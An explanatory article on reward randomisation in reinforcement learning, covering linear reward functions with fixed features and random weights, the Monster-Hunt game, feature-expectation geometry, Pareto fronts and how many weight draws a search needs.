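# Linear reward functions with fixed features and random weights as a search space for reinforcement learning

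## Reinforcement learning and rewards written as weighted sums

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers normally write one reward function and keep it, but in reward randomisation they deliberately vary it. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features (things that can happen, such as eating an apple), where each weight sets how much a feature is worth. They then keep the features fixed, pick the weights at random and train an agent on each resulting reward function. Some of these agents behave in ways that the original reward would not have produced, and a few may score better on the original reward than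 an agent trained on it directly.

### Policies and returns

The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, and the actions are what it can do there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. Training is a search for a good policy.

A good policy does more than collect the largest reward at the next step. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns a high reward now, but the battery is low, and a drone that stays will soon fail altogether. Leaving to recharge earns less at first and more in the end. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

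G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a discounted reward of 0.99¹⁵, about 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets about 0.84. Discounting thus gives the agent a slight incentive to be quick. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, with a probability of 1 − γ that it ends.

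Both the world and the policy may involve chance, so a policy is judged by its expected return, the average over many episodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Optimality depends on both how the world works and the reward function, so changing only the reward function can change which policies are optimal.

### Policy gradients, actors and critics

In most current work the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable parameters, θ. Policy-gradient methods improve it by small steps. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out well more probable and the others less so. The oldest version, REINFORCE, uses this update:

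θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Gₜ is the return from step t onward, b(sₜ) is a baseline, and η scales the update. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

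A natural baseline is the expected return from the current state. Actor-critic methods estimate it with a learned value function, usually a second network. The policy network is the actor and the value network is the critic. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 6 from the current state, the agent takes an action that earns a reward of 2, and the critic estimates a return of 5 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate of the return is 2 + 0.99 × 5 = 6.95. This is higher than 6, so the update raises the action's probability.

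Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most of the experiments on reward randomisation, is an actor-critic method that discourages large changes to the policy in each update. It computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

All these methods learn from what the current policy does and from small variations on it. If a very different policy would do better, but every policy between the two does worse, the updates don't push the current policy toward the better one.

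### The reward as a weighted sum

Designers often write rewards as weighted sums without commenting on the choice. Bista's reward for the drone adds service quality and subtracts energy use, collisions and rule violations, each multiplied by its own weight. Changing only the weights changes the drone's behaviour. It wastes energy if the weight on service is too large, and gives users poor coverage if the weight on energy is too large.

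In general, let φ(s, a) be the feature vector, a list of d numbers that describe what happened when the agent took action a in state s. Let w be the weight vector, d numbers that give the worth of each feature. The reward is their dot product:

R_w(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

The search space is the set of all such rewards in which every weight lies between −C_max and C_max, where C_max is a positive number the designer chooses. The weight vectors fill a d-dimensional cube centred on zero, with sides of length 2C_max, and each point in it defines one reward function.

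The reward has to be linear only in the weights. A feature can be any function of the state and action, such as a distance, a count or a yes-or-no test. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that almost any game designed by humans fits this form, because its rewards depend on a handful of objects or events. A navigation task typically has two features, closeness to the target and whether the agent has arrived. A strategy game gives points for destroying each type of unit.

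Using a short list of fixed features still restricts the reward function severely, and the restriction is deliberate. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that the linear form covers every possible reward function if there is one feature for every combination of state and action. But then there are as many weights as combinations, and random draws would mostly be noise. A short feature list keeps the draws close to the structure of the original task.

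### Monster-Hunt

Tang and colleagues use a small game, Monster-Hunt, that illustrates all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. Two agents, one monster and two apples occupy a five-by-five grid. At each step an agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and the monster moves towards the closest agent. An agent that steps on an apple gains 2 points. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points. If both agents catch the monster at the same moment, each gains 5 points. After any of these events, the apple or monster reappears on a random square.

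Each agent has three features per time step, each of them 0 or 1:

| Feature | Original weight |
|---|---|
| Both agents catch the monster together | 5 |
| The agent eats an apple | 2 |
| The agent meets the monster alone | −2 |

The original game therefore has the weight vector [5, 2, −2]. More than one feature can be nonzero at once. If the agents trap the monster on a square that also holds an apple, the one that gets the apple has φ = (1, 1, 0) and earns 5 + 2 = 7. Both agents share weights, but each has its own features, since one may be eating while the other is running away.

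Tang and colleagues set C_max to 5, just large enough for the cube to contain the original game. The linear reward needs only three numbers, while an unrestricted reward table with an entry for every arrangement of two agents, a monster and two interchangeable apples on 25 squares would need several million.

Suppose an agent stands next to an apple, with the monster two squares away and its partner on the monster's far side. Under [0, 5, 0], only apples earn a reward, so the agent should take the apple and look for the next one. Under [5, 0, 0], only a joint catch earns a reward and meeting the monster alone carries no penalty, so the agent should head for a square where it and its partner can meet the monster together. Under the original [5, 2, −2], the right move depends on what the partner is about to do.

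The trained agents' behaviour largely confirms this. With [0, 5, 0] they eat apples and avoid the monster, although that reward doesn't penalise meeting it. With [5, 0, 0] they can learn to go to one corner together and wait for the monster to come to them. The game has no action for standing still, but a move into the border has no effect, which is presumably why they use a corner. The grid, the monster's movements and the possible actions are the same in every case.

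The networks are also small. Each agent's policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units and takes ten numbers as input, the coordinates of the two agents, the monster and the apples. The value network has hidden layers of the same size but takes both agents' observations as input. Episodes last 50 steps, with γ = 0.99.

### Why search over rewards at all

Even when the aim is to do well at [5, 2, −2], it can help to train on a different reward, because direct training tends to get stuck. A simplified calculation shows how this happens.

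If an encounter with the monster is treated as a single choice, and the partner arrives at the same moment with probability p, going for the monster earns 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 points on average. That is positive only if p is above 2/7, about 29%, and it beats the certain 2 points of an apple only if p is above 4/7, about 57%. Two untrained agents wandering around the grid will rarely reach the monster together, so p starts low. The updates make both agents less likely to approach it, which lowers p further, and they end up eating apples separately.

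That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, because an agent whose partner only eats apples does worse by hunting the monster. Hunting together is also an equilibrium and gives more reward, but both agents have to switch at the same time to reach it. The real game is more complicated than a single choice, since it runs for many steps and the monster chases the agents. Even so, Tang and colleagues found that ordinary policy-gradient training settled on the lower-reward kind of equilibrium.

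When an agent gets stuck, the standard fix is to make it explore more. One method makes the agent act at random some fraction of the time, and another gives it a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Neither suits this problem well. If each agent acts at random in one step out of ten, both do so in only one step out of a hundred, and few of those steps will bring them both onto the monster. Random actions also lead agents to meet the monster alone, which teaches them to stay away.

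A more refined remedy is to reward the agent for novelty. Tang and colleagues tested a count-based bonus of 0.3 divided by the number of times the agent has made the same observation, so it falls to 0.03 by the tenth time. The bonus leads agents to unfamiliar arrangements of the board, but it fades with repetition and does not change their odds at the monster. Agents trained with it did not reach the better strategy that reward randomisation found.

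With weights [5, 0, 0], approaching the monster earns 5p on average and an apple earns nothing, so the monster is the better choice for any p above zero. Each agent's approach raises p for the other, so the feedback that ruined cooperation under the original weights now strengthens it. The designer can then score the resulting policies in the original game with [5, 2, −2]. A behaviour that was hard to reach under one reward may be easy to reach under another and still score well under the first.

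The argument for drawing weights at random is that nobody has to know in advance that [5, 0, 0] is the helpful vector. However, many draws will give useless behaviour, and each draw takes training time. A policy that was stable under the drawn reward may also not be an equilibrium under the original reward, in which case it needs further training on that reward.

### Where the idea comes from

Linear rewards entered reinforcement learning through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and tries to work out which reward function would make it optimal. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed a version of this problem in control theory in 1964, and Ng and Russell were the first to formulate it for the kind of decision problem that reinforcement learning studies. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000)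 used a table of rewards when the number of states was finite and a linear approximation when it might be infinite. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits every behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

Abbeel and Ng built on the linear form four years later. Their motivating example was driving, where a person trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and many other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to these factors. So they recorded two minutes of driving in a simulator and had an algorithm find weights that would reproduce it. They did this for five driving styles, using the same 15 features for lane position and distance to the nearest car. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the "nice" style, which avoided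 other cars, and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, which hit as many as possible.

Random weights play a minor role in the same paper, where Abbeel and Ng used them to generate test problems on a grid. The algorithm had to imitate an expert whose reward it could not see. Tang and colleagues used random weights to search for behaviours. They keep the feature vector, randomise only the weights, train on each sampled reward, and evaluate the resulting policies in the original game. They acknowledge Forestier and colleagues (2017) as partial forerunners, who trained a single agent on many objectives, all of them distances to objects. The ambiguity that made inverse reinforcement learning difficult has a different effect here. If many weight vectors share an optimal policy, many draws will lead to the same behaviour.

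### What the designer has to choose

The recipe leaves four choices open. The feature list probably matters most, because the weights can only trade off what the features record. No feature in Monster-Hunt measures the distance between the agents, so no draw of the weights can reward them simply for staying close. They will stay close only if it helps with monsters or apples. The distribution of the weights comes next. It determines how often a rare but useful combination is drawn, and so how many draws the search needs.

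The bound C_max sets the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doesn't change the optimal policies, so in theory any positive bound gives the same search. In practice, the size of the rewards affects how stably the networks train, and Tang and colleagues chose the bound with that in mind. Finally, the designer has to decide whether to train a separate policy for each weight vector or a single reward-conditioned policy that takes the weights as an input and has to work for all of them.

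## Why a linear reward makes the space searchable

A linear reward for Monster-Hunt has three weights, so trying ten values for each gives 1,000 reward functions. An unrestricted reward has a separate number for every combination of state and joint move. There are about 75 million combinations, so trying ten values for each would give about 10 to the power of 75 million reward functions. Tang and colleagues call the space of valid rewards "intractably huge".

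A linear reward makes the space searchable partly because it has few parameters. Scoring a policy under new weights also takes little computation, and the weight space divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own best policy.

### Scoring one policy under every reward

The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of its features over an episode:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

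This is a list of d numbers, so it places the policy at a point in d-dimensional space. In a 50-step game of Monster-Hunt with γ = 0.99, each coordinate lies between 0 and 39.5, because each feature is 0 or 1 at every step and the discount factors add up to 39.5.

Let J(π, w) be the expected return of policy π under the weights w. Then:

J(π, w) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R_w(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

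= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= w · μ(π)

The first line is the definition of expected return, and the second replaces the reward with a weighted sum of features. The weights are the same at every step of every episode, so they can move outside the expectation. Each weight then multiplies the expected discounted sum of its feature. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses the same derivation for features that a network has learned.

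The weights don't appear in μ(π), so a designer can measure a policy once and then score it under any weights with a dot product. Suppose a pair of Monster-Hunt agents averages discounted totals of 4 joint catches, 1 apple and 2 solo encounters with the monster. The pair scores 5 × 4 + 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 18 in the original game, 5 under [0, 5, 0] and 20 under [5, 0, 0]. For 100 policies and 1,000 weight vectors, the designer needs 100 evaluations and 100,000 dot products, and a computer can do the dot products in a fraction of a second. Without the identity, each of the 100,000 combinations would need its own set of test episodes or a fresh pass over stored ones.

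The designer can estimate feature expectations from sample trajectories, according to University of Toronto course slides on Abbeel and Ng's method. The designer runs the policy many times, adds up the discounted features in each episode and averages the totals. The size of the weights limits how much errors in these averages affect the score. Monster-Hunt has three weights, each at most 5 in absolute value, so if each average is off by at most 0.1, the score is off by at most 3 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.5.

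*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes the same separation for successor features, which are feature expectations from a given state and action. However, a dot product only scores an existing policy and does not produce the best policy for new weights. To see how the best policy depends on the weights, we need to look at the whole set of feature expectations that policies can reach.

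### The shape of the achievable set

Suppose one policy has feature expectations (4, 0) and another has (0, 4). If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose which policy to follow, its feature expectations are (2, 2). Biasing the coin gives the other points on the line between them. The set of achievable feature expectations is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

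If there are finitely many states and actions, the set is also a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces and a finite number of corners. The reason lies in the policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) write the return for any reward as the average reward under this measure.

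The discounted frequency of visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted arrivals from all states. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, write this as one linear equation per state and also require every frequency to be non-negative. These conditions define a polytope in a very large space, with one dimension for every combination of state and action. Feature expectations are weighted sums of the frequencies, so the set of achievable feature expectations is a projection of this polytope into d dimensions, and is therefore also a polytope.

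Each corner belongs to at least one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. By a standard result, any single reward function has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses this to show that deterministic policies are enough for every choice of weights. The survey covers multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. The mathematics is the same here, with features in place of objectives.

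Geometrically, the weight vector w is an arrow from the origin, and the return w · μ is larger for points further along the arrow's direction. Training to find the best policy means sliding a plane perpendicular to the arrow outward through the polytope until it is about to leave. The last point the plane touches corresponds to the best policy. For almost every direction of w, that point is a single corner. If the arrow is perpendicular to an edge or face on the far side of the polytope, the plane touches the whole edge or face, and all its points give the same return.

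*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that, when rewards depend only on the state, every reward function has an optimal policy at some corner of the polytope, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. An infinite set of rewards thus reduces to a finite list of behaviours. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) points out that an agent with one policy for each corner can solve every task in the space. With one feature per state, though, the polytope has as many dimensions as there are states, and the list of corners can be very long.

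Random weights are a simple way to find corners. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) uses them because listing all the corners is difficult. It samples a random reward vector and uses a convex solver to find the best achievable occupancy measure, which is a corner with probability one. The experiment used 500 uniformly sampled directions. This method is close to reward randomisation, but it uses an exact solver instead of a neural network, so it avoids training that gets stuck.

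### Four policies and their weight regions

In a problem with two features, the achievable set might have four corners, each corresponding to a policy. Policy A collects only the first feature, C collects only the second, B collects a good amount of both, and O collects neither.

The weight region of a policy is the set of weight vectors for which it is best. We can find it by comparing returns. Under weights (w₁, w₂), A earns 4w₁, B earns 3w₁ + 3w₂, C earns 4w₂ and O earns 0. So A beats B when w₁ is greater than 3w₂, and A beats O when w₁ is positive. Together these conditions also guarantee that A beats C. The other regions follow in the same way:

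| Policy | Feature expectations | Best when | Angle of region | Share of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | w₁ > 0 and w₁ > 3w₂ | 108.4° | 30.1% |
| B | (3, 3) | w₁ < 3w₂ and w₂ < 3w₁ | 53.1° | 14.8% |
| C | (0, 4) | w₂ > 0 and w₂ > 3w₁ | 108.4° | 30.1% |
| O | (0, 0) | w₁ < 0 and w₂ < 0 | 90° | 25.0% |

Each region is a wedge with its point at the origin. The boundary between A and B runs in the direction (3, 1), at 18.4° to the first axis and perpendicular to the edge from A to B. The boundary between A and O runs at −90°. A's wedge lies between them and spans 108.4°. If the direction of w is uniformly random, the chance of finding A is 108.4 / 360, or 30.1%.

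B has the smallest region although it collects the most in total. In two dimensions, the angle of a region is 180° minus the interior angle of its corner, and the polygon's interior angle is 126.9° at B but only 71.6° at A and at C. A search with random directions therefore tends to find extreme policies more often than balanced ones. If the original reward were (1, 1), B would score 6 and both A and C would score 4, so the search would find the best policy least often. How often it finds each policy depends on how the designer draws the weights.

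### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The best achievable return, as a function of the weights, is the largest of the policies' returns:

V(w) = max(4w₁, 3w₁ + 3w₂, 4w₂, 0)

With w₂ = 1 − w₁, the optimal return can be plotted against w₁ from 0 to 1. Up to w₁ = 0.25, the best policy is C and the return falls from 4 to 3. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the best policy is B and the return stays at 3. Beyond 0.75, the best policy is A and the return rises back to 4. Each straight piece of the graph shows the return of one policy, and two policies tie at each bend. The graph is convex and piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight pieces and bends only upward. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value always has this form.

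As the weights change, the optimal return changes continuously, but the optimal policy changes in jumps. B stays optimal as w₁ moves from 0.3 to 0.7, whereas moving w₁ from 0.24 to 0.26 replaces C with B and changes the feature expectations from (0, 4) to (3, 3). *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) describes the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the mapping from reward parameters to policies is "both nonsmooth and highly redundant".

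Suppose a designer adjusts the weights slightly, trains a new policy, and checks whether it scores better on the original reward. With perfect training, the score does not change until the weights cross a boundary, so small adjustments don't show which direction to search. Random draws can land in a distant region without that information.

Many of those draws are redundant. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on evenly spaced weights in Four-Room, a grid world in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. The 64 weight settings produced only 12 distinct trade-offs according to their results table, or 14 according to their text. They suggest that many settings led to the same policy and that training may have failed to find a solution for others, so the geometry may not explain all of the repetition. They consider the repeated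 training wasted computation.

Jiang and colleagues studied policies penalized for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty smooths the problem, so the solution changes gradually as the weights change, but it doesn't make the coverage even. They found that in some places a small change in the weights moves the solution a long way, while in others a large change hardly moves it.

If one policy is best at two weight vectors, it is also best at every weight vector on the line segment between them. The difference between its return and any other policy's is linear in w, so if it isn't negative at either end, it can't be negative in between. A designer who finds that policy B is best at both (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) therefore doesn't need to train on (0.5, 0.5).

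Convexity also limits how much training on a new weight vector could improve the return. Suppose the designer has trained only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), finding A and C, each with a return of 4. Both policies score 2 at (0.5, 0.5). The best return there can't exceed 4, the average of the best returns at the two trained vectors, so an undiscovered policy could gain at most 2. Training there finds B, which scores 3. These shortcuts assume that each training run finds the true optimum, which often doesn't happen with neural networks.

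### Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

Another policy, D, is deterministic and has feature expectations (1.5, 3.2). It collects more of the second feature than A or B, and more of the first than C or O. None of the four beats it on both features, so a person could reasonably prefer it. Yet D is optimal only when the weights are (0, 0), where every policy ties.

This is because D lies inside the polygon. The edge from B to C is on the line x + 3y = 12. With weights (1, 3), which suit D best in comparison with B and C, D scores 1.5 + 3 × 3.2 = 11.1, while B and C both score 12. Whatever direction the weights point in, some corner scores higher than D, so drawing more weights won't help.

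The multi-objective literature has long studied this problem. Its central concept is the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If only deterministic policies count, D is on the front. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that combining several objectives into a single number has fundamental limitations as a way to find policies on the front. Weighted sums, in particular, miss any solution where the front curves inward, as *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) explains.

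In a mining example from Roijers and colleagues, one policy sends the equipment to a site with only one mineral, another to a site with only a second mineral, and a third to a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if that site has too little of each mineral, no pair of prices makes it the most profitable.

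The standard test problem is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine loses one point per step and finds more valuable treasures further away. Each of its ten treasures offers a different trade-off between value and time. Shah and Jeewa trained on 11 evenly spaced weight settings in a version whose Pareto front curves inward, and weighted sums found only two of the ten policies, those for the nearest and furthest treasures. The discounted treasure and time totals they reported (γ = 0.9) are (1, −1) for the nearest and (18.61, −8.64) for the furthest. The preferred policy switches at a treasure weight of about 0.30, so four of the settings favour the nearest treasure and seven favour the furthest. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps several trade-offs at once instead of using weights, found nine of the ten policies.

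How much a weighted sum misses depends on the problem. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) redesigned the map of Deep Sea Treasure so that the policy for each treasure is best for about 10% of weight vectors. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) reports that in a version with three objectives, 9 of the 25 solutions on the Pareto front lie inside the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all 25, so weighted sums cannot select them.

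Most of this literature allows only positive weights, because more of an objective is always better. Reward randomisation also draws negative weights, which can recover some of the missing policies. Roijers and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With positive weights, the third action is never best. With weights (−1, −1), the actions score −3, −3 and −2, so the third is best. It is at a corner of the achievable set, on the side facing the origin. D is inside the polygon, so negative weights can't recover it.

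A nonlinear formula can select D. The Tchebycheff function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each feature, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy mainly by the largest result. With an ideal point of (4, 4) and weights of (1, 4), D's shortfalls of 2.5 and 0.8 become 2.5 and 3.2. D ranks first because its largest weighted shortfall is 3.2, compared with 4 for B and C and 16 for A and O.

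With a nonlinear scoring function, the return no longer splits into a sum of per-step rewards. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0), an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and no discounting. The total equals the ideal point and scores 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on rewards that add up over time, so they can't be applied directly. The dot product of the weights and feature expectations no longer gives the score either.

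In reward randomisation, these gaps do no harm if the aim is to do well under an original reward that is linear in the same features, because some corner is always at least as good as D. They matter more if the designer wants varied behaviours, such as a range of partners for training another agent. Training that stops short of the optimum may still produce something like D, but only by chance.

### What changes when policies can be random

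D was on the Pareto front only because the comparison left out randomized policies. An agent that follows B in half of its episodes and C in the other half has feature expectations of (1.5, 3.5), which matches D on the first feature and beats it on the second. If the agent follows B in 55% of episodes and C in 45%, it gets (1.65, 3.45) and beats D on both features.

The one-state problem with three actions works the same way. At γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives (10, 10), and choosing between the other two by a coin toss at the start gives (15, 15). Alternating between those two actions also beats the third action, giving about (15.8, 14.2) without any randomness. Roijers and colleagues show that mixing corner policies produces every trade-off that matters once random policies are allowed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*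 (2026) proves, for long-run average costs, that any point on the front is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives.

The designer may not want an average over episodes. The mixture of B and C behaves like B in some episodes and like C in others, but never like D. Roijers and colleagues also note that deciding medical treatment by a coin toss may be inappropriate. In such cases, a mixture does not make up for the missing trade-offs.

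Neural-network policies usually randomise at every step instead of choosing between policies at random once at the start. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable set of these policies is convex when the numbers of states and actions are finite, although researchers had long believed that its shape was irregular. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) also describes the set as a convex polytope. Every policy on the front is therefore optimal for some weights, so in theory weighted sums miss none of them.

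In practice they still miss nearly everything between the corners. The policies on the edge from B to C are optimal only for weights exactly proportional to (1, 3), and a continuous random draw has zero probability of producing such weights. Even exact weights wouldn't help much, because B, C and all the points between them would then have the same return, and training could end at any of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that almost all weights lead to corners, and that even the smallest error in a carefully chosen weight vector moves the solution to a corner.

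They fix this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a constant α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This curves the flat edges of the achievable set, so each weight vector has a single best solution that changes continuously with the weights.

The four policies show the effect if we treat them as the options in a single choice with α = 1. The best probability for each policy is then proportional to e raised to the power of its return. At weights (0.2, 0.8), the agent chooses C 51% of the time and B 42%. At (0.3, 0.7), it chooses C 40% and B 49%. Without the bonus, it would switch from always choosing C to always choosing B.

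The bonus also changes the problem the agent solves. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Lu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.02 to 0.8. Larger values made training faster and more stable, but final performance was worse at 0.8.

### Why the argument covers only one agent

This geometry assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't adapt to it. Monster-Hunt has two learning agents, so only part of the argument applies. Each agent's expected return is still the dot product of its reward weights and its feature expectations, because the derivation doesn't depend on the number of agents. But those feature expectations now depend on both agents' policies, so the designer has to measure them again whenever the partner's policy changes.

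If the partner's policy is fixed, the partner is effectively part of the world, and the agent has its own polytope. A different partner gives a different polytope, so the weight vector alone no longer determines the best policy. This is why eating apples separately and hunting together can both be equilibria under the original weights.

The coin-toss argument for convexity also fails when the agents randomise independently. Suppose each agent makes a single choice between the monster and an apple. If both hunt, each has feature expectations of (1, 0, 0), and if both eat, each has (0, 1, 0). A shared coin would give both agents (0.5, 0.5, 0), with no solo encounters. Separate coins cannot produce this result, because an agent that hunts half the time avoids solo encounters only if its partner always hunts, and the partner then meets the monster alone half the time.

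Tang and colleagues train the two agents separately, each on its own reward. Two runs with identical weights can therefore end in different behaviours, so the size of a weight region no longer gives the chance of finding a behaviour. A single controller that chose both agents' moves would restore the polytope, because it would be one agent with 16 actions.

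## How the weights are drawn and how many draws are needed

A random search finds a policy only if it draws a weight vector in that policy's weight region. The probability depends on the region and on the distribution of the weights. Designers usually draw weights uniformly from a cube or a sphere, or pick a short list of vectors by hand.

### Cubes, spheres and hand-picked lists

To draw from a cube, the designer picks each weight separately and uniformly between −C_max and C_max. Tang and colleagues define their search space this way. To draw from a sphere, the designer takes d numbers from a normal distribution and divides them by the length of the vector they form, which makes every direction equally likely. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses draws from the sphere as a baseline.

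The best policy depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and weights drawn uniformly from a cube centred on the origin do not cover directions evenly. With d features, the cube extends √d times as far towards a corner as along an axis. The volume in a narrow cone around a direction grows with the d-th power of that distance, so the draws are d^(d/2) times as dense in the direction of a corner as along an axis. That factor is 2 for two features, 5.2 for three and 100,000 for ten.

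At a corner all the weights have the same size, and on an axis only one feature counts. The cube therefore makes rewards in which many features matter about equally more likely. The factor of 100,000 compares two extremes, and most draws fall in between, so a more practical measure is the chance that one weight is more than twice as large as every other. For a cube this chance is 1/2^(d−1), or 25% with three features and 0.2% with ten. For a sphere it is about 38% with three and 6% with ten. The sphere is the better choice for a designer with ten features who expects single-feature rewards to be useful.

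With two features the difference is small. In the four-policy example, the cube raises the share of the balanced policy B from 14.8% to 16.7%. The signs of the weights matter more. Work on multiple objectives often uses only non-negative weights that add up to 1, and a uniform draw from those finds B half the time but never finds O:

| How the weights are drawn | A | B | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
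| Uniform on a circle | 30.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% | 25.0% |
| Uniform in a square | 29.2% | 16.7% | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| Non-negative, adding up to 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues define a cube, but the vectors they report look hand-picked. In one Monster-Hunt experiment they used eight, six of which contain only the values −5, 0 and 5. A continuous draw has zero probability of producing an exact 0 or 5, and even a uniform draw of whole numbers from −5 to 5 would produce such a vector only 2% of the time. In Agar.io, an online game where players control cells that eat smaller cells, they used four vectors in one version and five in another, counting the original, and every weight was 0, 0.5 or 1. Their game experiments show that the cube contains useful vectors, but not how often a uniform draw would find one.

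### The units of the features

Weights drawn uniformly from a sphere are spread evenly over directions for only one choice of feature units. Suppose the first feature in the four-policy example is a distance, and the designer switches from metres to centimetres. Policy A's feature expectations change from (4, 0) to (400, 0) and B's from (3, 3) to (300, 3). If the designer draws the weights as before, w₁ now almost always determines which policy is best. B's region shrinks from 53.1° to 1.5°, or 0.4% of directions, and A's grows to 49.5%, although the policies and the world have not changed.

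Monster-Hunt mostly avoids this problem because all its features are 0 or 1. In Escalation, another of Tang and colleagues' games, two agents score by stepping together onto a lit square that keeps moving. One feature records whether both are on the square, so it never exceeds 1. The other counts their consecutive joint steps and can reach 20 or more. Both weights are bounded by 5, so random draws give the count far more influence.

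A simple precaution is to divide each feature by its typical size, such as its standard deviation over some recorded steps, before drawing any weights. The choice of units then has no effect, but this scaling is still a choice about how much each feature should matter.

One advantage of drawing weights uniformly from a sphere rather than a cube is that rotating the feature axes doesn't change the distribution of reward functions. With a cube, the rotation can change the distribution because the corners point in new directions. This matters most when a network learns the features, because the learned axes may have no particular meaning.

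### The coverage formula

If a policy's region has probability p, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. To find it with 95% probability, the designer needs

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. With uniform directions, B has p = 0.148 and needs 19 draws. It needs 17 with the square and 5 with non-negative weights. After the switch to centimetres it needs 705.

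The number of draws needed to find every policy depends mostly on the size of the smallest region. Twenty draws find all four policies with 95% probability, one more than it takes to find B, the policy with the smallest region. With 100 policies whose regions are equally large, finding them all with the same probability takes about 760 draws.

The formula assumes that training always finds the optimal policy. If it succeeds only half the time, the probability that a draw produces B halves, and the number of draws needed rises from 19 to 40. The designer also doesn't know p in advance. Dividing the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once by the number of draws so far gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next draw will produce a new behaviour. If two behaviours have appeared exactly once in 30 draws, the estimate is about 7%.

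Tang and colleagues bound the success rate of policy-gradient training in the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose stag or hare. In one version they tested, both players get 4 if both choose stag and 1 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose hare gets 3 and the other loses 50. They show that training from a random starting point gets both players to choose stag at most 3.8% of the time, so a 95% chance of success takes at least 78 restarts. They then draw all four payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1, train on those, and prove a success rate of at least 40% per draw, so six draws are enough for the same 95% chance.

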